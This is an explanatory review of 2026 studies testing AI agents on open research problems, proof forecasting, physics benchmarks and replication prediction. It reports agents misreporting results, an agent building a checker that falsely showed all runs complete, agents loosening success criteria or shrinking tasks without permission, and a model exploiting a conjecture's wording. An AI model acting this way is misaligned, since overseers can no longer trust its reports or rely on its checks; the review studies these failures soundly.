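*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), an October preprint, tested still newer models on problems with no published answer. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to their own papers and listed what a successful one would have to contain. This produced 15 problems in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and the full list of requirements. It had no time limit, and the researchers restarted it up to five times if it stopped before it considered the work complete.

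None of the 135 resulting papers met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check, which includes checking whether the numbers in the paper match the logs.

| Agent's model | Papers that passed the whole integrity check (of 15) | Integrity items passed | Research items passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% | 74.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% | 80.0% |
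| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 60.2% |
| Three open-weight models | 0 | 54–65% | 44–53% |

The score of zero makes some of the papers sound worse than they were, because a single failed item disqualified a paper. In 128 of the 135 submissions, required files or records, such as a plan dated before the experiments began, were inadequate. A paper without such a plan can still contain a useful result, but 83 submissions also missed the scientific targets. If a paper had to pass only 90% of the items about scientific success, four of Astra's 15 papers would have qualified.

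GPT-6 Astra also graded all the papers, including its own, so its lead may partly reflect a preference for its own work. The improvement from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is harder to explain that way.

Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 submissions to find out what went wrong. In 58, the agent checked its own work too leniently. In 34, it recognised that it had missed a requirement but documented the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of fixing it. In 21, it reduced the task without permission, for example by running fewer experiments. These counts combine results from different agents, so they don't show how often the best ones behaved this way.

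In one project, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but the program that launched the experiments included them at only one. Fable then wrote a completeness checker that took its list of experiments from the launch program instead of the plan. The checker reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although four planned runs had never started. Fable also relied on the checker in later reviews, so it never discovered the missing runs.

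GPT-5.6 Sol's new method beat the existing one on one split of the data but did worse when fitted to the full dataset. After many attempts to improve it, the model acknowledged that the method also missed its efficiency target and performed worse on all three materials meant to test whether it would transfer. The model then wrote the paper around these results.

Reporting negative results is much better than burying them. Lee and colleagues still count the agent's decision to publish one as a failure, because it had unlimited time and stopped pursuing the goal. But these are open problems, so nobody has shown that every target is achievable, and a scientist might also have published the negative result. The decision is easier to criticise when an agent has barely explored the alternatives.

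### Two unpublished questions, graded by the original authors

The best evidence that agents give up on alternatives too early comes from a smaller experiment. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a preprint first released in July, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two NeurIPS conference submissions that were not yet public. The questions were how to control the "personas" that a language model adopts, and how to detect that tabular data no longer resemble the data a model has learned from. Claude worked on each question for up to six days, in a scaffold called OpenClaw, with $3,000 for model use and separate credits for running experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the result as a conference reviewer would.

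The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by 24 hours and request a more readable draft. This surprised the researchers' collaborators, since 9 of the 11 who responded had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

Both graders rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Kirgis and colleagues attribute the failures to five causes:

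- The agents misjudged what a publishable result requires. They tested good initial ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, then drew broad conclusions.
- They responded to criticism without creativity. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later named, but the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims.
- They didn't backtrack far enough. The agent working on tabular data rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but it spent them on a paper arguing that no such detector could work.
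- They managed their resources badly. Both finished with more than half of the model budget unspent, although neither paper had met the agents' own standard.
- They drifted from their instructions. One planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

The grader of the tabular-data paper called its conclusion "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy", because the failure of a few detectors doesn't show that none can succeed. The task may have encouraged this conclusion, since it required a paper and gave the agent no way to report that it had found nothing worth publishing.

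To check whether the scaffold had caused the problems, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular-data project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. Sol used a real dataset, whereas Opus had relied almost entirely on artificial changes, but it also ran experiments that were too small and found nothing new. It made the opposite budgeting mistake from Opus, spending the $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left.

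Two projects are too few to establish how often agents fail. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred solutions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which could have affected the study's design or interpretation.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a paper more attractive. But Opus 4.8 failed the integrity check on all 15 of Lee and colleagues' problems, each time because the paper didn't match the code. The two studies used different definitions, since a careless mismatch fails Lee and colleagues' check but isn't deception. The instructions may matter too. Kirgis and colleagues told the main agent to double-check its helper agents' work, and it caught all five false reports that the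 researchers found in the logs.

### Results that look normal to the agent

Many of the agents described so far had noticed the problem. *AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a June preprint, describes cases where none of the agents did. Its system, Agon, divides research among agents that plan, write code and audit. In one case, a robot-control program never touched its target object in 1,280 attempts, but the system recorded every attempt as a normal completion. It also accepted videos that showed grippers closing on empty air.

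Agents also explained bad results without looking for the cause. In one case, an inverted reward made a search algorithm expand the worst option at each step, but the agent blamed the poor performance on how the algorithm balanced exploring new moves against repeating good ones. In other cases, agents loosened the criterion for success instead of fixing the algorithm, which raised one success rate from 0% to 100%.

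Sun and colleagues separate these failures of perception from failures of reasoning, in which an agent has the relevant information but draws the wrong conclusion. They describe four:

- Agents announced breakthroughs too early. One took a fall in training error from 0.37 to 0.09 as evidence of learning, while the robot's success rate was still exactly zero.
- Agents accepted criticism without checking it. A reviewing agent that had read only a paper's abstract claimed that the paper conflicted with a new idea. The conflict didn't exist, but the other agent changed the idea to avoid it.
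- Reviewing agents marked down risky ideas, even when success would have mattered a great deal.
- Agents lacked practical knowledge that papers leave out, such as which intermediate results are a sign of trouble.

The second and third failures can reinforce each other, because a cautious reviewer and an obedient author will gradually turn an ambitious idea into a safe one. The developers observed these failures in their own system. They give no comparison with human teams and no rates, so it is unclear how common the failures are.

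### Why agents don't act on what they find

Weak scaffolds are one possible explanation, which Ríos-García and colleagues tested by running the same models in two scaffolds. The choice of scaffold accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation in success, while the models' reasoning ability, measured with separate questions, accounted for 41.4%. But both scaffolds were minimal, with no separate planner or reviewer, so this result is weak evidence about what a more elaborate scaffold could achieve.

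The later studies don't settle whether the failures come from the models or the scaffolds. Fei and colleagues attribute them to the models because the same failures recur in all eight combinations of model and scaffold. However, six of the eight used Claude Code, and no model ran in more than one scaffold. Kirgis and colleagues changed the model and the scaffold together. After their pilot runs, they also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the OpenClaw scaffold, with limited success.

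Lost context explains some failures but not the most striking ones. Over several days, a scaffold has to compress or discard earlier messages, so an agent may forget a page limit. But the agent with the NMR spectrum dismissed the mismatch only two messages after pointing it out, and the energy-demand agent's report contained both a claim and the assessment of its baseline that undermined that claim. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the scaffold bug forced 14 context resets in one project and five in the other, yet the two papers failed in similar ways.

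Ríos-García and colleagues also tried giving agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run. In the procedural domains, one or two steps were enough to improve results. When identifying molecules and ions or planning syntheses, agents improved only when given nearly the entire run.

The remaining explanation is training. If developers reward a model for correct answers or finished reports, it gets no reward for reopening a question when a result looks wrong. This is plausible, but none of these studies varied the training. The closest evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, who ran several Claude models in the same scaffold. Opus 5 passed 59.5% of the integrity items and Opus 5.5 passed 90.4%, so changing the model alone can greatly reduce misreporting. We can't tell from this comparison which difference between the models was responsible.

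Ríos-García and colleagues want developers to reward sound reasoning steps as well as correct answers. Fei and colleagues suggest a remedy that needs no new training, though they haven't tested it. If an agent reviews its own work and judges a result uninterpretable, the scaffold could block the report until the agent changes the result or the claim. This rule would have stopped the energy-demand report, but not the project in which Fable's checker counted 41 of 41 runs, because the agent in that project had not detected that anything was missing.

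## How often are models confident and wrong on research-level questions?

ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, a leading model, predicted that it would solve about 54 of 87 open conjectures but solved nine. Leading models do much better on well-posed physics questions with known answers, where most of the apparent errors that experts examined were faults in the tests. Nobody has yet measured how often a model is wrong when it presents a long new proof as finished.

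### A hundred conjectures the model chose itself

In their November 2026 preprint *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which studies curved shapes with differential equations. The model had to be at least 50% confident of proving or disproving each one in one or two focused sessions. On 12 August it gave each conjecture a probability of success between 50% and 99%. It then worked on all 100 until 1 September, with web search, computing tools and parallel copies of itself.

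The researchers excluded 13 problems from the main analysis. Eight already had solutions, three were not clear true-or-false questions, and two had a loophole in their wording that the model exploited. The model solved nine of the other 87 (10%), although its mean stated probability was 62%.

| Stated probability | Problems | Mean stated probability | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
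| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 (0%) |

The request may have inflated the probabilities in the lowest band, because a model that finds fewer than 100 suitable problems can complete the list only by overstating its confidence in the rest. But this can't explain the overconfidence in the upper bands. The model gave 26 problems a probability of 70% or more, with a mean of 76%, and solved six of them (23%).

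Khaitan and colleagues point out that mathematicians also misjudge which problems they can solve, and sometimes waste years on one. No mathematician made forecasts for these 87 problems, so the study can't show whether the model was worse at forecasting than a person.

### Poor probabilities, but perhaps a useful ranking

The model's Brier score, the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome, was 0.351. A constant forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, and one of 10% would have scored about 0.09. The model did worse because its forecasts were all 50% or higher, while 78 of the 87 attempts failed.

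The model's forecasts had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also called AUC) of 0.714, compared with 0.5 for random forecasts. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen solved problem had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unsolved one, with ties counting as half. It depends only on the order of the forecasts, so subtracting 50 percentage points from every forecast would have greatly improved the Brier score without changing the AUROC.

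A ranking like this can help someone decide which problems to try first. The model solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75%, and five of the other 70. A mathematician with time for only 17 problems would have got four solutions by following the ranking, compared with about 1.8 on average by choosing at random.

But there were only nine successes, and they weren't independent, since one argument solved two linked problems and another solved three. When Khaitan and colleagues kept related problems together in their calculation, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes chance. They also don't report how much effort the model spent on each problem. If it spent more effort on problems it rated as promising, its forecasts would look more accurate than they were.

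### A reduction mistaken for a proof

Many of the high forecasts were based on a plausible plan that covered only part of the proof. One conjecture is that a catenoid in hyperbolic space has index four. A catenoid is the shape of a soap film between two rings, and index four means that there are exactly four independent ways to deform it slightly and reduce its area. The model put its chance of success at 85%. It then showed that the conjecture holds if two explicit quantities have the right signs, but it never proved that they do, and the conjecture is still open.

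The model failed in a similar way on the only problem with a 90% forecast. It reduced a question about the index of another surface to a family of inequalities, which it couldn't prove. In some problems, numerical checks gave the right sign, but the margin shrank to zero as a parameter approached an extreme value. A reduction can leave all the difficulty in a calculation that looks routine, which makes the proof seem mostly done.

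These were forecasting errors. By the end, the model did not claim to have solved any of the problems it left open, and a separate copy had to check each solution it did claim.

### Confident answers that were wrong

Models without such checks have presented false proofs as finished. First Proof, a test from early 2026, consisted of ten unpublished lemmas (smaller results used in a longer proof) whose proofs were known to their authors. According to The Sociable, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten, but expert reviewers found only two correct. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that amateurs and professionals who built scaffolds around public models solved one more. Google and OpenAI at least partly solved eight, possibly with unreleased models. Newer models have since replaced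 the public ones.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), a September preprint from the company Toryx, tested six agents, each running on a different company's model. The agents searched a folder of invented financial documents for the answers to 41 questions. Each agent attempted every question three times and was asked to rate its confidence in each finished answer from 0 to 100. When the folder also contained irrelevant documents, the agents gave 167 wrong answers with a confidence rating. The rating was 80 or more for 120 of them (72%) and below 50 for 15.

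The 72% falls to about 50% under a provisional re-scoring that counts fewer answers as wrong. The original grading software searched each answer for the expected text, so it could mark "$8.4M" wrong when the answer key had "$8.4 million".

Neither percentage measures calibration. A model that always stated 95% confidence and was right 95% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, yet all its wrong answers would be confident. The accuracy of an agent's confident answers is more informative. With the irrelevant documents present, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 118 answers a confidence of 90 or more, averaging 98, and 81% of them were right. Claude Fable 5 gave 81 answers a confidence that high, averaging 94, and 89% were right. These figures use the original scoring, so they may exaggerate the overconfidence. The questions were also about finance, so the results don't show how often the agents would be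 wrong about science.

### Models that miss their own mistakes

Overconfidence would matter less if models found their mistakes on a second look. In a July preprint, *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) tested whether they do, using three worlds with unfamiliar physics. In the first, force is proportional to speed instead of acceleration. In the second, which follows Aristotle, heavier objects fall faster. In the third, every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% per second.

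Each model read a list of everyday observations, inferred the rules, restated them precisely and used them to predict new situations. In a final session, it reviewed its own work for errors. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each did this five times per world.

In the shrinking world, the models always predicted the right direction of change, but 23 of their 60 numerical predictions had the wrong size. The usual mistake was to assume that energy shrinks by 1% per second and calculate everything else from that. For a weight on a spring, the size of the swing is proportional to the square root of the energy, so under that assumption it would shrink by only about 0.5% per second. A 10 cm swing would measure about 6 cm after 100 seconds, instead of the correct 3.7 cm.

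| World | Runs with an error | Reviews that reported no error |
|---|---|---|
| Force proportional to speed | 6 | 5 |
| Aristotle's physics | 9 | 7 |
| Everything shrinks by 1% per second | 15 | 10 |

The samples are very small, so five misses in six runs are compatible with a true miss rate from about 44% to 97%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also accounts for nearly half of the flawed runs. It missed the error in 12 of 14, compared with 6 of 10 for Opus 4.7 and 4 of 6 for GPT-5.5.

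Some of the "errors" were breaches of the test's strict rules. For example, Zhang banned terms from standard physics such as "inertia", even when a model used them only to reject them. One could defend a review that found nothing wrong with the physics in such a run. The figures also leave out runs without errors, so they don't show how often a model wrongly doubted correct work.

Reviews by related models can also miss errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a proof that GPT-6 Pro drafted and OpenAI's Codex reviewed. OSVerify, a separate AI checker, then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found no errors, but OSVerify found another that invalidated it. OSVerify's developers report this case and had reason to choose one in which their tool did well. They have also run OSVerify on GPT-5.6 Sol, so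 its advantage may come from how it organises the checking rather than from a better model.

### Physics questions graded by experts

*Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions* (Venugopalan and Kim, 2026) describes a study in which specialists wrote 67 questions about high-temperature superconductors and scored six systems' answers without knowing which system had produced them. The study appeared in March 2026, but the researchers had accessed the systems, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, in December 2024, so the results are for older models. The systems often failed to recognise that later work had disproved a hypothesis, and those that relied on the open web tended to mix established theories with speculation. The two best systems, Google's NotebookLM and a custom tool, answered from a selected library of 1,726 sources.

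Newer models do much better, and their published scores have understated the improvement. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, a September preprint, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists re-examine six physics benchmarks. They corrected the grading and repaired or removed defective questions. The table shows the average share of attempts that GPT-5.6 Sol got right.

| Benchmark | Questions before and after | Original score | Corrected score |
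|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100, 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100, 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 202, 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70, 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

The physicists attributed only 19 of 308 apparent errors to the model. In 194 cases the question or its reference answer was defective, and in 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key gave the equivalent √6P/18. A CritPt question left out a convention that changes the answer by a factor of four.

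The before and after scores cover different sets of questions, so the gains should be read with caution. On HLE-Physics, the original score corresponds to about 96 correct answers out of 202 and the corrected one to about 91 out of 116. The score rose because the physicists removed 86 questions, so the gain depends on whether they were right that those questions were defective. CMT-Benchmark gives better evidence because the physicists kept 49 of its 50 questions, repaired 29 and used the same grader before and after. On CritPt, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on 56 questions with their original wording, graded against reference answers the physicists had derived themselves.

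For four of the benchmarks, the physicists checked only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed every time. They would have missed any question where the model's answer matched a wrong answer key, so the corrected scores may be slightly too high.

The remaining mistakes often come from not checking what the question asks or whether a principle applies. In one problem, the model found the correct factors, 48, 16 and 128, in all four attempts, but each time added their reciprocals instead of the factors themselves. In another, it applied a centre-of-mass argument to where a projectile's fragments landed in all four attempts, although the fragments could land at different times. Asking the model again would not have exposed either mistake.

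High scores on these benchmarks also don't show that a model can do physics research. Ansari and colleagues tested the kind of agents that have succeeded in mathematics on several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents didn't fully solve any of them.

### What a formal proof guarantees

In mathematics, software can check a proof without an answer key. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and earlier results, so it doesn't overlook gaps (*PaperFormalizer*, 2026). But Lean checks the statement that someone typed in, which may differ from the one in the paper.

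One of the loopholes Khaitan and colleagues list is in a conjecture about functions of a certain kind. It said that any such function satisfying a given equation must be quadratic, for any value of a parameter *a* outside a given range. When *a* is 0, every such function satisfies the equation, so the model chose one that isn't quadratic, and Lean accepted the counterexample. The proof was correct for the conjecture as written, but the mathematicians who proposed it were interested in other values of *a*.

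Several formal proofs of the solved conjectures assume geometric facts without proving them, because Lean's mathematical library lacks much of geometric analysis. For these proofs, Lean verifies only that the conclusion follows from the assumed facts.

Models can make formal checks more reliable by catching the mistakes people often make when they translate statements into Lean. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated and reviewed 50 statements by hand, then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look for errors. The models found mistakes in 11 of the translations. In seven other cases, they found that the published paper had omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

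Someone who trusts Lean still has to read a theorem's statement and the definitions behind it, but that can be much less work than checking the proof. In an example from *LeanReviewBench* (2026), a theorem about Brownian motion depends on 227 items in a Lean project, and a software tool selected 14 of them for a person to check.

### The 722 manuscripts from OpenAI

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, that an unreleased model had largely written. A day later it withdrew three. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also repaired proofs and corrected claims in 14 others. It says an internal audit found the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372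 math problems*.

The 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but they are only the ones that turned up within a day. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without a Lean proof, which are more than half.

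Checking those is slow, partly because some of the manuscripts are hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them "AI slop". Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory and considered seven relevant. Only one of the seven had a Lean proof.

Asking another model doesn't establish whether a result is correct either. A mathematician writing in ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and its response described at least one high-profile result as "a serious hallucination". That description could be correct or another confident mistake.

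OpenAI reports that roughly 42% of the main results have Lean versions, but some of these cover less than the manuscript does. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) examined 38 groups of results, 19 of which were labelled as having their main result covered by Lean. In at least two of the 19, the Lean files it inspected covered only part of the claims. *LeanReviewBench* describes a manuscript that requires a complex (a shape built from points, edges and triangles) to be two-dimensional. The Lean version omits this requirement, as OpenAI's documentation acknowledges. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) mentions a preprint objecting that parts of OpenAI's earlier written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, don't match their Lean versions. Such a mismatch wouldn't imply that the written proof is wrong.

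OSVerify's developers report that it found a nontrivial proof error in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems, such as the Kakeya problem in four dimensions. OpenAI's internal review had missed the errors and experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions still held after revision.

Even checking all 722 manuscripts wouldn't show how often the model is confident and wrong, because they are only a selection of its results. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results the company judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve too. Mathematicians would also need to know how many of those it had claimed to solve, and how confident it was.

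## Can models predict experimental results, replications and the next steps of a field?

In a recent test, language models predicted the results of new experiments about as well as specialists did, but only the specialists were more accurate when they were more confident. No automated system has clearly beaten groups of people, or a formula that uses little more than the original p-value, at forecasting whether a published finding will hold up in new data. Models can often pick a field's next step from a list, but they are much worse at naming it unaided.

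### Why forecasts test judgment

Predicting results from after a model's knowledge cutoff is a good test of its judgment because the model can't remember them. Scientists make the same kind of forecast when they decide whether an experiment is worth the money. Evaluators can check the predictions against the actual results, without a panel of experts to rate the answers.

Leakage, where the answer reaches the forecaster early, spoils the test. It can happen when a model's knowledge cutoff is inexact, or when an agent finds the paper reporting the result through web search, so testers have to switch search off or restrict it to older pages. The question can also give the answer away. If every question describes an advance that happened, a model that always answers yes gets full marks. Testers therefore add false versions, but these may be recognisably false. The safest test uses outcomes that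 nobody has published yet.

### Two early successes

BrainBench, from 2024, tested whether models and neuroscientists could tell a study's real abstract from a version with altered results. Experts wrote 200 of the test cases and GPT-4 wrote another 100, according to The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes*. The models averaged 81% and the neuroscientists 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Neuroscientists with the most expertise in the topic reached only 66%, while a version of the open model Mistral further trained on neuroscience papers scored 86% (Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes*). The models tested, which included Llama 2 and Galactica, are now long outdated.

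Choosing between two versions of an abstract is easier than predicting a result without any options to choose from. The rest of the abstract is the same in both versions, so a reader can also look for the one that is more internally consistent.

Also in 2024, Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments, in which researchers show people different texts and compare their answers. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured ones, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. For experiments unpublished at GPT-4's training cutoff, the correlation was 0.90, so leakage doesn't explain the result. But correlation doesn't measure whether the predicted effects are the right size, since predictions that were all exactly twice the measured size would still have a correlation of 1.

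### Predicting results in physics, chemistry and biology

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), an April preprint, is a harder test. Specialists took 405 experiments from papers published after March 2025 and described the system, the conditions and the measurements, but not the outcome. About 40% of the questions are multiple-choice, 32% require a written answer and 28% require a number within a range the specialists considered acceptable. The models had no web access.

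The 15 models got between 14% and 26% right. A separate group of experts, each working in their own specialty, got about 20%. The multiple-choice questions have three or four options, so a model that guessed on those and got everything else wrong would score roughly 10% to 13%, not far below the weakest models.

Models and experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. Experts were right on about 5% of the questions they judged impossible to predict and 80% of those they judged very feasible. The models were right on about 20%, whatever rating they gave.

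Since the experts averaged only 20% overall, the very feasible questions can't have made up more than about a fifth of the total. Being able to identify them would still be useful to a laboratory. Out of 100 planned experiments, an expert might identify up to 20 as predictable and be right about 16 of them. A model might also get 20 of the 100 right, but the laboratory wouldn't know in advance which 20.

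The models did better on the questions that experts had rated as feasible. The questions therefore differ in how predictable they are, but the models' own ratings did not reflect this. A laboratory could ask a specialist which results are predictable and use a model's forecasts only for those.

BrainBench had found the opposite, that models were more often right when they were more confident. One possible reason is that BrainBench measured confidence by how much more probability a model assigned to one abstract than the other, whereas Sehwag and colleagues asked models to rate their own confidence. A model's internal probabilities may contain information that its stated confidence leaves out.

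Background facts selected by experts raised accuracy by about 3 points on average. They helped even when the model already knew them, which suggests that models don't always use the relevant knowledge they have when making a prediction. Asking the models to write their own background notes usually made the predictions worse.

Newer models have since replaced the strongest ones tested, which include GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Some leakage into the training data is also possible, because GPT-5.4, from the same family as GPT-5.2, has a listed cutoff of August 2025, months after the first of these papers could have appeared. But leakage would have raised the scores, which were still low.

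### Which of two machine-learning ideas will score higher?

A small model trained on a narrow forecasting task can beat a much larger model without that training. In a May 2026 preprint, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan collected methods from public leaderboards in language technology. They removed the names and results, paired the methods, and asked models which of the two had scored higher on a given benchmark. After training on about 10,600 pairs, Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, was right on 77.1% of 869 new pairs. GPT-5, without this training, was right on 61.1%. A version of the small model that explained its reasoning before answering reached 71.4%.

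Qwen3-8B without the extra training scored far below the 50% that guessing should give (the preprint gives both 30% and 20%). Perhaps many of its answers were unusable, or an answer counted only if the model chose the same idea after the two were swapped. In the second case, guessing would give 25%, and GPT-5's 61% would be further above chance than it looks.

The test is also only partly a forecast. The test ideas come from the same leaderboards and years as the training ideas, so the small model could learn which kinds of method tended to win on each. The results were already public, and GPT-5 may have been trained on some of the papers. Mule and colleagues report that the skill carried over somewhat to other fields and to papers from 2024 onwards. Predicting which idea will score higher on a benchmark doesn't show whether either is worth pursuing.

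### What it means for a finding to replicate

Researchers usually count a finding as replicated if repeating the study with new data gives a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

The largest recent evidence comes from SCORE, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA funded to test whether people and machines can judge the credibility of research. Its teams tried to replicate findings from 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences and succeeded with 49%, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). On average, the new effects were less than half as large as the originals. The success rate depends heavily on how a successful replication is defined. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) applied 13 definitions and got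 rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, so a forecaster needs to know which definition will be used.

### People and machines as forecasters of replication

SCORE collected human forecasts from prediction markets and small groups. In the markets, people traded contracts that paid out if a finding replicated, and the price served as the forecast. The groups discussed each paper before giving their estimates. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, a preprint, reports a median AUC of 0.76 for both methods, where chance would give 0.5. The markets classified 73% of the findings correctly and the groups 68%.

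Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that three machine systems in the same programme couldn't separate findings that replicated from those that didn't. One was a market of trading bots, and others used techniques such as knowledge graphs. The systems are poor evidence about current language models. Their developers also designed them to predict what human experts would say, so even a perfect system would have copied the experts' mistakes. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, a May 2026 preprint, reports that markets where people traded alongside bots mostly did as well as or better than markets of bots alone.

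Newer systems competed in a public contest, the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025). Teams received each claim with details of the article and statistics such as the p-value, and estimated the probability that the claim would replicate. The outcomes in the first round were unpublished, which ruled out leakage. Answering 50% every time gives a Brier score of 0.25.

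| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams that beat a Brier score of 0.25 | 0 of 10 | 15 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Replication rate of the top-rated fifth minus that of the bottom-rated fifth | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

Forecasts improved substantially after the first round, probably in part because teams could then train on the first round's outcomes. But the table uses each team's best set of forecasts, and teams could submit up to three sets in the first round. Picking the best set after the results are known makes every team look somewhat better than it would in practice.

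The Center for Open Science suggests that teams did worse in the third round partly because they expected claims to replicate at the earlier rate of about 54%, but only 46% did. This can explain only a little of the decline. If forecasts are otherwise sound, being 8 points too high on average adds 0.08², or about 0.006, to the Brier score. That could move a team from just below 0.25 to just above it, but several teams scored much worse. The third round also moved from general social science to studies of health behaviour, and with only 41 claims, chance could have had a large effect on the scores.

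Human forecasters have scored higher than automated methods at predicting replications, but the comparison doesn't establish that people are still ahead. *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a preprint about the contest's first two rounds, reports a median AUC of 0.53 in the first and 0.66 in the second, compared with 0.76 for SCORE's human forecasters. The human figure is based on only 37 replications. If about half of them succeeded, that figure is compatible with a true AUC anywhere from roughly 0.60 to 0.92. The humans also judged different claims from those in the contest. The contest allowed any automated method, so its results don't show how much language models contributed.

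*Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) has language models play the participants in a study, rather than forecast its result, and checks whether the original effect appears in their answers. The test covered only 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a well-known replication project that published its results in 2018, so the models may have read about the outcomes.

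### A forecast from the p-value alone

Any system that forecasts replications should have to beat a simple statistical rule. In their August 2026 working paper, *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, Vu and Faridani derive one that needs only the p-values of a field's published studies.

A p-value of 0.05 means that the estimated effect was 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, a replication of the same size would land above 1.96 half of the time and below it the other half, so its chance of being significant would be 50%. But the true effect is usually smaller, because studies that just reach significance have often had a lucky sample. The rule therefore averages over all the effects that could have produced the p-value:

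chance of replication = Σ (probability of a true effect, given the p-value) × (power of the replication for that effect)

Vu and Faridani use all the published results in a field to estimate how common small and large effects are, correcting for journals' preference for significant findings. They estimate that a finding with p = 0.05 has a 25% chance of replicating at the same sample size in experimental economics, 22% in psychology, and 10% for social-science experiments in *Nature* and *Science*.

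They tested the rule on 70 studies that had both replication results and prediction market forecasts, this time using the replications' actual sample sizes. The rule had a Brier score of 0.216 and the markets 0.220. The rule was better in economics, the markets were better in social science, and the two tied in psychology. The overall difference is too small to matter, even though the market prices combined the judgment of many researchers who could read the papers and the rule used only test statistics.

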